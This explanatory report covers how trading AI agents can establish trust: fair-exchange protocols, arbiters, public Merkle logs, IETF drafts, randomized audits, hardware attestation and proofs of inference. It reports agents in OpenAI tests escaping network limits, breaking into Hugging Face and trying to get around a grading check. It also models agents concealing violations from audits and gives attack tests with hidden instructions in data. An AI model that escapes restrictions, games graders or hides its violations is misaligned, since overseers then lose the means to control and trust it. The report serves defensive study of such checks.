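A repeatable calculation prevents the operator from announcing a false total for data that everyone can see. The data is harder to secure. The inputs include trust scores and a filter for false identities, both from a registry that one organisation runs. If the registry wrongly scored 40 real companies as fake, everyone would recompute the same wrong count, though the companies might notice and object. In the first stage, only verifiers who have signed data agreements can see the underlying records, for privacy reasons. Kroehl plans to replace this later with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data.

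The conditions measure how widely and evenly companies have adopted the scheme. A rejected seller would still need to recompute the decision on its case to find out whether the operator broke the marketplace's rules.

Kroehl's company sells the system, and his evidence for it is preliminary. By June 2026 its registry held only dozens of agents. He reports that the calculation can run on a test network, but that some parts needed for real use were unfinished and nobody had tested the defences against attackers at scale. The oracle problem is more firmly established than his solution, because it arises for any scheme that replaces a certifier with a measurement.

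### Why a fair trade needs a trusted third party

Some tasks need a trusted party even in theory. One is fair exchange, in which either both sides get what they agreed on or neither does. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to buy a €50 digital report on steel prices from a company it has never dealt with. Whether the agent pays first or the seller sends the report first, the other side can keep what it received and give nothing in return.

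In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner published a proof that no protocol can guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner credit Even and Yacobi with an earlier proof, from 1980, and sketch it. It starts from the assumption that a fair protocol exists, in which the two sides exchange messages in rounds. In some round, say the eighth, the agent first has enough information to use the report. The seller doesn't trust the agent, so it takes part in that round only if it has already secured the payment. After the seventh round, then, the seller has the money and the agent doesn't have the report. A dishonest seller could stop there, so the protocol isn't fair.

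Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that the two sides need a party they both trust even in a model where messages arrive within a known time, so slow networks don't explain the need. Selling the report as fifty €1 pages would limit the loss to €1, provided that a single page is worth something by itself, but one side would still have to go first in each exchange.

The theorem is about exchanges, not audits. It shows that no system can guarantee fair trades between strangers without something they both trust. A third party that the two sides trust for one trade is enough, so the theorem doesn't show that the purchasing agent needs an auditor, let alone one that everyone trusts.

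Designs that promise "trustless" trade still require trust in the system that carries out the trade. In *The Agent Economy* (2026), a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) holds the buyer's money and releases it when the seller proves that the work is complete. The two agents don't need to trust each other, but both must trust the contract's code and the blockchain that runs it.

Popular payment systems don't always provide even this much protection. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines x402, a standard that lets agents pay for web services with cryptocurrency. Within seven months of its launch in May 2025, x402 handled more than 100 million payments worth $24 million. The payment becomes final before the buyer receives the result, so a dishonest provider can keep the money and withhold the result. Many buyers could accept that risk on an average payment of about 24 cents,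 but it would be reckless for a €19,000 order. The paper proposes a design that uses secure chips to tie payment to delivery. This design assumes that the chips and their makers' attestation systems are sound and that the blockchain works.

The third party may also have to judge the goods. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a text on a certain subject and supplies a program that checks it for keywords. A seller who sees the program can paste the keywords into any text and pass. In some newer systems, another AI agent assesses the work before the buyer's money is released. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of trade between agents, warns that this evaluator is a new party to trust, and that a provider could bribe it or secretly run it.

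### Calling on the third party only in a dispute

A trusted third party doesn't have to handle every trade. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging digital signatures, which needs the third party, or arbiter, only if one side cheats or crashes. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters*, set out its four steps. Applied to a contract for ball bearings, they would be:

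1. The purchasing agent sends its signature in a locked form that only the arbiter can open.
2. The seller's agent sends back its own locked signature, with a proof that the right signature is inside.
3. The purchasing agent sends its signature unlocked.
4. The seller's agent does the same.

If the seller disappears after the third step, the purchasing agent gives the arbiter its own signature, and the arbiter unlocks the seller's. If the purchasing agent disappears after the second step, the seller can get the agent's signature in the same way. If the seller never answers the first message, the purchasing agent can ask the arbiter to cancel the deal, and the arbiter will refuse any later request to complete it. Without that option, the seller could wait a week and complete the contract only if steel prices had moved in its favour.

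This greatly reduces the arbiter's work, since honest parties with working computers never need it, but they must still trust it just as much. In *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues proved that in any fair and timely protocol of this kind, a player who delays calling the arbiter gives the other side an advantage. The seller might use the delay to look for a better offer.

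Dividing the trust among several arbiters can fail if they don't communicate with each other. For example, a contract might have three arbiters, one of them corrupt, and need any two to complete it. A dishonest buyer cancels with the first arbiter. The honest seller then tries to complete the contract, but only the second arbiter helps, because the first has cancelled and the corrupt third refuses. The buyer then completes the contract with the second and third arbiters, so it gets the seller's signature and the seller gets nothing.

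Küpçü and Lysyanskaya proved that designs of this general kind are safe only if every arbiter is honest, so they are no better than a single arbiter and may be worse. The arbiters can avoid this problem by working to shared deadlines with roughly synchronised clocks, or by agreeing on each decision. The number of messages needed for agreement grows with the square of the number of arbiters.

Parties can also divide their trust among pieces of hardware. In *A Topological Condition for Solving Fair Exchange in Byzantine Environments*, Garbinato and Rickebusch give each party its own trusted device, such as a tamper-proof chip. They show that a fair exchange is possible exactly when every honest party can reach a majority of the devices by a route no dishonest party can block. This requires no central company, but everyone has to trust all the devices, including the one in a stranger's computer.

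### Six reasons to trust another agent

Every design relies on something, so the French firm and the seller have to decide what they are willing to rely on. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six bases for trust between agents. The table applies each one to the purchase and lists who or what the parties would still have to trust.

| Basis | What it means here | What it assumes | What the parties still have to trust |
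|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, such as an auditor's certificate | At least one issuer is trustworthy, and the credential really belongs to this agent | The issuer |
| Claim | The agent's own description of itself | The owner is honest, or lies come to light later | The agent's owner |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what the agent did | People can specify what needs proving, and the technology is sound | The chip maker or the cryptography |
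| Stake | A deposit that the owner loses if the agent misbehaves | The owner cares about the money, and someone can reliably establish fault | Whoever rules on fault |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier deals | Feedback is honest, identities last, and the agent wants future business | The raters and whoever keeps the ratings |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | People can identify the dangerous actions, and the limits hold | Whoever sets and enforces the limits |

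Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, mainly because each fails in a different way. A credential may remain valid after the agent's behaviour has changed. A good reputation doesn't protect the agent from a hidden instruction in the next catalogue it reads, and a dishonest owner can build up a good record on small deals and then cheat on a large one. A deposit won't deter an owner who could gain more by cheating. A proof can confirm that the agent followed its instructions even if those instructions were harmful.

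Combining these bases for trust can cover some of their gaps. Proofs give an arbiter objective grounds for taking a deposit, and a spending limit reduces the damage if everything else fails. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, already combines several. The agent never handles sensitive payment details directly, and a signed mandate shows that the user authorised the purchase, though not that the agent had good reasons for choosing the supplier.

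Hu and Rong propose four tiers, with more evidence required as the possible harm increases. Reading a public catalogue would need little more than the agents' descriptions of themselves and a limit on how often they can make requests. A small, reversible payment would need a signed instruction, a record and perhaps a small deposit. A purchase with serious consequences would need proofs or several validators, tight permissions, and a deposit or insurance matched to the worst-case loss. People would also have to oversee the agents where lives are at stake.

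This is a sensible way to limit the use of demanding checks, but Hu and Rong based it on a comparison of designs and didn't test it on working agents. How well it works would depend largely on how a platform measures possible harm. If the platform assessed each order separately and reserved its strictest checks for purchases above €20,000, the ten €19,000 orders for bearings would all go through with only the weaker checks.

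## Public logs that anyone can check

A valid signature on an order shows who signed it, but it doesn't stop a company from deleting its copy when a dispute begins. A public log makes the deletion visible. The closest precedent comes from web browsers, which constantly connect to unfamiliar sites.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that bank. The browser's maker keeps a list of trusted authorities. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site, so a break-in at one authority endangers every site.

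### DigiNotar and the logs that followed

In July 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fake certificates, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. The attacker used some of them to pose as Google and spy on about 300,000 Iranian Gmail accounts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of certificate issuer DigiNotar*. That estimate is based on 300,000 requests from Iranian addresses to check whether a certificate was still valid. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, points out in *Operation Black Tulip* that some browsers never send such requests, and that attackers could have blocked or faked them.

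DigiNotar took a month to notice the break-in and then kept it quiet for almost two more months. It became public only because an Iranian Google user noticed someone hijacking their connections, according to Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog. DigiNotar's own records did not show some of the certificates, according to a Slate article quoted by Schneier on Security, so an auditor who relied on those records would have missed them. Mozilla and Microsoft stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, according to BTW Media, and the company went bankrupt.

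Certificate Transparency was a response to these attacks. It leaves the authorities in place but makes their certificates public. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs, whose operators return signed receipts. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without receipts, so a fake certificate is of little use against their users unless it is in the logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

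In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a test certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec reported 23 such certificates, but Google soon found more in the logs, and Symantec's count rose to over 2,600. After further problems, Chrome stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old systems in 2018.

The logs help only if somebody looks at them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring missed them, and it learned of them only when outsiders reported them in September 2025.

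A log also provides no way to punish anyone. The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which certificate authorities to trust, and they can disagree. Microsoft trusted Fina, for example, while Google and Mozilla did not. No one yet plays this role for agents. A payment network or a large marketplace could do so by refusing business from companies whose logs are inconsistent, but everyone would then depend on its judgement.

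### How a log proves what it contains

The proofs rely on hashes, the digital fingerprints mentioned earlier. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

Suppose the French firm's log has eight entries, and the fifth is the order for ball bearings. The log's software arranges them in a Merkle tree:

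1. It hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It hashes neighbouring pairs together, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. It pairs those up and hashes them again, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes the last two together to get a single hash, the root.

The root depends on every entry, so altering any entry changes it. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

To prove that the order is in the log, the operator sends the seller an inclusion proof, which consists of h6, h78 and h1234. The seller hashes its own copy of the order to get h5. It combines h5 with h6 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the log contains the order exactly as the seller has it. The seller can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

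Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only one hash. For a log with a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes (640 bytes), because 2²⁰ is just over a million. In a simple hash chain, the seller might have to work through every later entry instead.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the seller saved the root when the log had six entries, when it was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The seller recreates the old root from h1234 and h56, then calculates the new root from all three hashes. If the results match the saved root and the log's current root, the first six entries are unchanged. If the firm had replaced the third entry, h1234 would have changed, and the operator couldn't produce a proof that fits both roots.

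A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, one for the seller and one for the insurer, and give both parties valid proofs. Independent witnesses make this harder. A witness signs a new root only after checking that the root is consistent with the last one the witness signed, and relying parties accept only roots with enough witness signatures.

Suppose there are five witnesses and a root needs three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the operator needs at least one corrupt witness to get two conflicting trees signed. If a root needs four signatures, the operator needs at least three corrupt witnesses, but the log stops whenever two witnesses are offline. The parties don't have to trust any particular witness, only that not too many are corrupt. They also have to decide which witnesses count as independent.

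### Two logs for one purchase

For the ball-bearing purchase, the natural approach is for each company to sign what it does and keep its own log.

| Step | Who signs it | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| The €20,000 limit | The French firm's purchasing manager | The seller, if it asks for proof of authority |
| Catalogue entry | The catalogue operator | The French firm, whose agent read it |
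| Order | The purchasing agent, with a key that the firm controls | The seller |
| Quote and acceptance | The sales agent, with a key that the seller controls | The French firm |
| Payment | The payment network | Both companies |

Suppose the firm's log shows an order for 4,000 bearings and the seller's shows one for 40,000. Each company had its root witnessed on the night of the purchase, so neither can change its entry now. If the seller's entry carries the purchasing agent's valid signature, either the firm failed to log the real order or somebody else used the agent's key. Without that signature, the seller has no proof that the firm ordered 40,000.

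Comparing two ordinary files would also reveal the mismatch, but either company could have edited its file after the argument started. The public logs can't help if the companies colluded. They also can't show why the agent ordered 40,000, although a signed copy of the catalogue entry might.

Keeping such a log takes little storage or computation. The hashes of the 60,000 messages the purchasing agent exchanged last quarter would take up less than 2 MB, and proving that any one message is in the log would take 16 hashes. The companies would still have to store the full messages.

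### The current proposals

Companies need a common format to compare logs easily. Much of the work on one is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Publication of a draft doesn't mean the IETF supports it.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the proposal closest to the purchasing example. The user, the agent and the outside service would each record their own actions. Every record would carry a shared identifier and point to earlier events, so that an auditor could later reconstruct the chain of events. In one example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight, three companies' agents handle the request, and the traveller gets a non-refundable business-class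 ticket. With linked records, the traveller could find out whose agent made the mistake.

Kühlewind and Birkholz let companies choose whether to add a public log and who runs it. Agents could also store their own records and exchange copies, but this requires more trust in each agent's owner. The September version of their proposal is an individual draft that expires in March 2027. In the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind, Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle ask to form a working group on the subject.

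Another draft, the AI Identity Management System, is further along because an IETF working group has taken it on. It requires tamper-evident audit records. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the draft's seven minimum fields cover the action an agent requested and leave out details such as an email's recipient. The French firm could presumably meet that minimum by recording that the agent placed an order, without giving the price.

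Other individual drafts differ mainly in who controls the log. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs each record and an independent custodian keeps the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained format in which signatures are optional. The log in *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) covers only events in the life of an agent's identity, such as its creation and withdrawal. The platform that issued the identity signs these entries, so the agent can't forge or omit them, but the log wouldn't contain the order for bearings. These versions of the three drafts were set to expire between late September and late November 2026.

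Most tool servers would need substantial changes to support any of this. In a survey reported in *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), 99.4% of more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif works for a security company and has proposed a remedy, so may have an interest in a high figure. But even if the true figure were much lower, the catalogue operator in the example would probably not be signing its entries today.

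### When a valid log is incomplete

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still leave out something important. Ghanem reports measurements from a verification provider that had read 3,413 public web addresses a total of 4,734 times and recorded a hash of each result. The provider had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the software's limit. The other eight were compressed pages cut off at the same limit.

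The hashes of these partial readings were correct, but they covered only the beginning of each page. That would have been true even if the provider had signed them, had them witnessed and computed them inside protected hardware. If the French firm archived a large catalogue with the same software, its record could be valid and still leave out a malicious entry near the end.

The provider also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between readings. In 294 of them, the length was the same, so anyone who compared only lengths would have missed almost every change.

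Ghanem's remedy is a declared-scope field, which states whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what was left out and why. Without this information, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that was observed. The field is separate from Ghanem's grade for evidence, because whether a record is complete doesn't show whether someone has tampered with it.

The field protects well against accidents but less well against cheating, because a firm that hid an order could also declare its log complete.

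Zhao shows that more cryptography can't prove that a log is complete. Suppose the purchasing agent's log contains two orders, both with a manager's approval. The log would look the same if the agent had also placed a third order without approval and not recorded it. An auditor who reads only that log therefore can't conclude that every order had approval, even if every signature and hash is valid. Numbering the entries would reveal a later deletion as a gap in the sequence, but wouldn't reveal an order that was never recorded, since it would leave no gap.

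Proving a violation is easier than ruling one out. If the seller has a signed order for €38,000 and a complete approval log contains no approval for it, the claim that every order was approved is false, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every order, from a source that the agent and its operators can't control.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed, intact log shows three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The gateway that handles all outgoing mail recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record shows that an email is missing from the log, but it doesn't show which of these happened.

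In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in agents' records. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. The test was small, but it is strong evidence that a tamper-evident log is not necessarily complete. The IETF's *VAP Framework* (2026) aims for "provably complete" audit trails, which would need records from outside the agent's own software.

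Certificate Transparency avoids part of the problem because browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. The parties to the purchase could copy this rule. The seller could refuse to ship until it has an inclusion proof from the French firm's log, and the payment network could refuse to pay for any order that isn't in both companies' logs. The logs would then cover every order paid through that network, but not necessarily orders paid another way, attempts that the firm's software blocked, or the reasons for the agent's choices.

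### Random audits of an agent that can hide its tracks

Even a complete log may be too expensive to read in full. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help analyse the evidence in its investigation.

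A cheaper option is to audit a random sample, which works if the threat of an audit deters misconduct. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), the economists Gans and Holden model when that happens. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation. If it commits the violation, it also chooses how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting its command history. The company that provides the agent commits in advance to random audits and writes the agent's training objective, including how heavily a detected violation counts against the agent.

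The standard economic answer is that a violation doesn't pay if the chance of an audit times the penalty exceeds the gain. Concealment changes the calculation. In simplified form:

Audit rate needed = (gain − cost of concealing) / (chance that an audit still finds the violation × penalty)

The agent will choose the concealment method that works best for it, so the company needs the highest rate that the formula gives for any method.

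Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the spending limit earns the agent 100 points and the penalty is 1,000. If the agent can't conceal anything and an audit always finds the violation, auditing 10% of orders is enough to cancel the expected gain. If the agent can spend 20 points to halve the chance of detection, the company needs to audit 80 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 16% of orders. Raising the penalty to 16,000 reduces this to 1%. But if the same 20 points would erase all the evidence, the agent gains 80 points whatever the penalty or the audit rate.

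Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not be able to find out whether an audit is coming, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

Durable records help meet the condition on evidence. If the seller and the payment network hold their own records of an order, the purchasing agent can't erase the evidence by editing its own files. If such records aren't available, the company has to make violations less rewarding, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping, or make concealment harder or less worthwhile.

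More auditing deters some violations, but it also gives agents that still break the rules more reason to hide their violations, so auditors may catch a smaller share of them.

Secrecy about which orders will be audited matters just as much. In the invented example, suppose the agent can give up 20 points to find out whether an order will be audited, and breaks the limit only when it won't be. On average it gains 100 points times the share of orders without an audit, minus 20. The company would have to audit at least 80% of orders to remove this gain, and a bigger penalty wouldn't help. A simple precaution is to record each order in the log first, then choose which ones to audit with a random draw that nobody could have predicted.

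Gans and Holden apply their model to the Hugging Face incident. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had got them, so they kept attacking other systems to find a way around that check. OpenAI's grading software ran no such check. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden attribute the failure to two other causes. They argue that the agents expected no penalty worse than losing credit for the task, and that OpenAI had decided in advance how the grader would work, which gave the agents a reason to learn about it.

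The model fits the US laboratory better than the two trading companies. The French firm doesn't write the sales agent's training objective, so it can't make that agent respond to a penalty of 16,000 points. It can only withhold payment, sue the seller or stop buying, and the seller can't lose more than it has. The results also depend on agents understanding the odds and responding to penalties as the model assumes. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change what an agent prefers.

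### Keeping prices private

Website certificates are public anyway, but a purchase order can contain prices, suppliers and delivery dates that both companies want to hide from competitors. The companies can keep the orders private and publish only the root of each log.

Outsiders who can see a hash can sometimes work out what was hashed. If a competitor knows everything in an order except a unit price between €1 and €10, there are only 901 possible prices in whole cents, and a computer can quickly hash the order with each one to find the match. Adding a long random number to the order before hashing prevents this, because the competitor would have to guess that number too.

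The firm can also hash each field of an order separately, with its own random number. It could then show its insurer the amount, the time and the manager's approval, prove that all three are in the log, and keep the supplier's name hidden. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes this kind of selective disclosure for agents' logs, using either Merkle proofs or zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an order was below €20,000 without revealing the amount. The paper sets out a vision and doesn't test it.

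Selective disclosure lets the firm choose what to reveal, so it can show the insurer ten orders that respected the limit and withhold an eleventh that did not. The insurer would need proof about every order in the log and some assurance that the log is complete. Zhao suggests that the independent record should hold only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and retention. For the spending limit, the payment network already has the amount and the time, so it would mainly need to add a reference to the approval.

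Timing can reveal information even when the contents are secret. If the firm publishes a new root after every order, a competitor can see how often the firm buys. Publishing one root a day hides this, but the seller may then have to wait until the evening for its inclusion proof.

Selective disclosure works much less well for checking whether an agent bargained honestly, because no single field contains the answer. The record format in IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) covers messages, tool calls and the agent's reasoning, and an auditor might need all of them to judge a negotiation. The sales agent's records could reveal the seller's lowest price, so someone both sides trust would have to read them in private.

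## Hardware attestation and proofs of computation

The French firm's log can show that its agent placed an order, but not what software the agent was running at the time. The firm might tell the seller that a small program checks every order against the €20,000 limit, then switch the program off because it slows things down. Three methods let a stranger check what a computer ran without relying on the operator's word. The operator can use hardware that signs a report about the software, attach a mathematical proof to the result, or let a second company repeat the computation. The methods differ enormously in price, and each still requires the seller to trust somebody.

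### A signed report from the hardware

Many server chips can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or alter. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running there. If the firm publishes the code of its limit-checking program and runs it in such an area, the check has four steps:

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, known as the measurement.
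2. When the agent places an order that passes the limit check, the program hashes the order and asks for a report.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the hash of the order.
4. The seller computes the measurement from the published code, hashes the order it received, and compares both with the report. It also checks that the signing key traces back to the chip maker or the cloud company.

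If the firm had changed one line of the program, the measurement would differ. The agent's instructions, including the highest price it will pay, can stay secret because the firm loads them after the hardware takes the measurement.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) assume that cross-platform agents have no universally trusted auditor, and offer attestation instead. They ran an open-source agent behind a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's actions or replies, in a protected area on Amazon's cloud. They then tried to cheat by editing the guardrail's code, altering the signed report and swapping the agent's reply. Verification caught all 210 attempts.

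The protection made the agent and its guardrail 25% to 38% slower. Producing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour, which is about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one but negligible compared with a €19,000 order.

In this design the seller has to trust Amazon, whose system takes the measurement and protects the signing keys. Jin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the agent's owner already relies on Amazon and nobody has to bring in another organisation. A Brazilian seller may well find Amazon easier to accept than a French auditor it has never heard of.

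The report covers only the program in the protected area. In the experiment, the agent's model ran elsewhere and the program reached it over the internet. The seller would learn that the limit check ran, but not which model bargained. To show which model it was, the US laboratory would have to attest its own servers. Anthropic has been researching servers of this kind, partly to protect its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

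### Checking another company's agent

The two trading companies also need a way to exchange such evidence. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, they start by swapping the public keys of their certificate authorities. Each authority can certify only its own company's agents, so someone who broke into the French firm's authority couldn't use it to pose as the seller.

When the firm registers its agent, its authority records the approved model and tools, and a hash of the agent's standing instructions, in the agent's identity token. Each request to the seller carries a signed report of what the agent is running now. If the report doesn't match the token, the seller's software rejects the request before the seller's agent reads it.

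The researchers tested the checks in a simulation of eight organisations, with 14 kinds of attack on one or two of them. They tried most attacks 75 times, three times for each combination of five models and five wordings. Without any checks, an attack failed only if the model refused to go along with it.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger without credentials asks for private data | 20% | 100% |
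| Somebody secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 79% | 100% |
| Somebody edits the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| The agent reads data that contains a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

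The substitute model did the job, so its behaviour did not reveal the swap, and only a direct comparison with the approved model exposed it. The checks took only about 174 microseconds per request and did not reduce the success rate on ordinary tasks, which was 92% with them and 91% without.

The overall figures have several limitations. For three of the attacks, the researchers measured only some stages and inferred the rest. On the other eleven, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. A panel of five AI models judged the outcomes, and four of the five were also among the agents under test. The agents ran on small or old models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones might refuse more of the attacks unaided. None of these limitations affects the main finding that the checks nearly always stopped a changed identity, model, tool or instruction but did nothing about an instruction hidden in the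 data.

The bigger weakness of ATI for strangers is that the computer that runs the agent also produces the report on it, and the prototype has no protected hardware to back up that report. The seller could detect that a hacker had tampered with an honest firm's agent, but a dishonest firm could run one model and report another. So for now, the seller has to trust the other company's machines, which are what it wanted to check. Protected hardware would let it trust the chip maker instead.

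### When somebody can reach the machine

Researchers weakened that trust in 2025 when they published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on the protected areas of major server chips. Both require physical access to the machine. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an attacker can use them to read protected memory and, on Intel's chips, to extract the key that signs the reports. With that key, the attacker can forge a report for a program that never ran.

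A full repair would require changing how the chips encrypt memory, and Sakurai considered it unrealistic to wait for that in 2026. The vendors instead try to show who has custody of the machine. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs a certificate for it. AMD can give a registered cloud company special signing keys, so that a report shows which cloud it came from. Sakurai proposes a similar certificate that any organisation could issue for Intel, AMD or Arm chips. It added about 5 milliseconds of delay on the Intel machines he tested.

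These measures change whom the seller trusts. They show that a machine belongs to a certain organisation, but can't protect the seller against that organisation or a dishonest employee with access to the machine. If the purchasing agent ran on a server in the French firm's office, the firm would have a motive to forge a report and the access to do it. If the agent ran in the cloud company's data centre, the firm would need an accomplice there. The seller should therefore insist on a machine run by a company with no stake in the negotiation. Ghanem's top grade for evidence also depends on trusting the machine's operator, since none of his grades covers an attacker who has broken the attestation system itself.

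### How a proof can be cheaper to check than to produce

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on any chip being honest. The laboratory first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. With each reply, it then sends a proof of this statement:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the reply, F is the procedure for running the model, W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, and r is the random seed that determines any random choices. Anyone can check the proof without the weights.

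A simpler test shows how to check a computation without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Say the laboratory claims that C is the product of tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recomputing C the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, v, and test whether A(Bv) = Cv, which takes only three million.

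If C is wrong in even one place, almost every choice of v exposes the error. When all the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, meaning that only remainders after division by p count, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, which is about one in two billion for a prime of about two billion.

Proof systems for language models also rely on the principle that a false claim fails nearly every random test. They cover steps other than multiplication too, and the checker no longer needs A and B. The random numbers come from a hash of the laboratory's commitments, so the laboratory can't pick convenient ones, and anybody can repeat the check years later. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights.

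### What a proof costs in late 2026

Until recently, such proofs required far too much computation to be practical for a large model. In early 2025, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) put the overhead at 10,000 times or more compared with running the model alone. Part of that overhead may have come from how people measured it, because *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 249 to 341 times for zkLLM, a 2024 system. Two systems from November 2026 have reduced the overhead further.

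Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from several universities and firms. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one graphics chip. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

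Sable, a rival system, proves a smaller model's computation at a lower relative cost. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that proving a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip and costs 6.4 cents.

| System | Parameters in the model | Proving time | Cost relative to running the model | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 249 to 341 times | Yes |
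| FlashProve | 400 billion | 59 seconds for 1,024 tokens, less per request in batches | 72 to 94 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | No |

The table is only a rough comparison, because the hardware differs and the systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only the single token that follows a stretch of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but with a looser test. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, while the US laboratory would need something like FlashProve.

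If the purchasing agent called its model 50 times during a negotiation, with 4,096 tokens each time, the proofs would cost $3.20 at Sable's rates and take 77 minutes on one graphics chip. The seller would have to download about 7 GB of proofs and use 16 minutes of processor time to check them. That is affordable for a €19,000 order, although closing the deal in five minutes would take a lot more hardware. The proofs would make no sense for the 24-cent payments typical of x402, because a single proof would cost over a quarter of the payment.

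The seller would also need to see the prompts, since each proof covers a particular prompt and reply. The prompts contain the firm's bargaining instructions, so the firm would want a proof that hid them too. The firm itself is the more natural user of these proofs, because it already knows the prompts and wants to check whether the laboratory, or a reseller in between, quietly switched it to a cheaper model.

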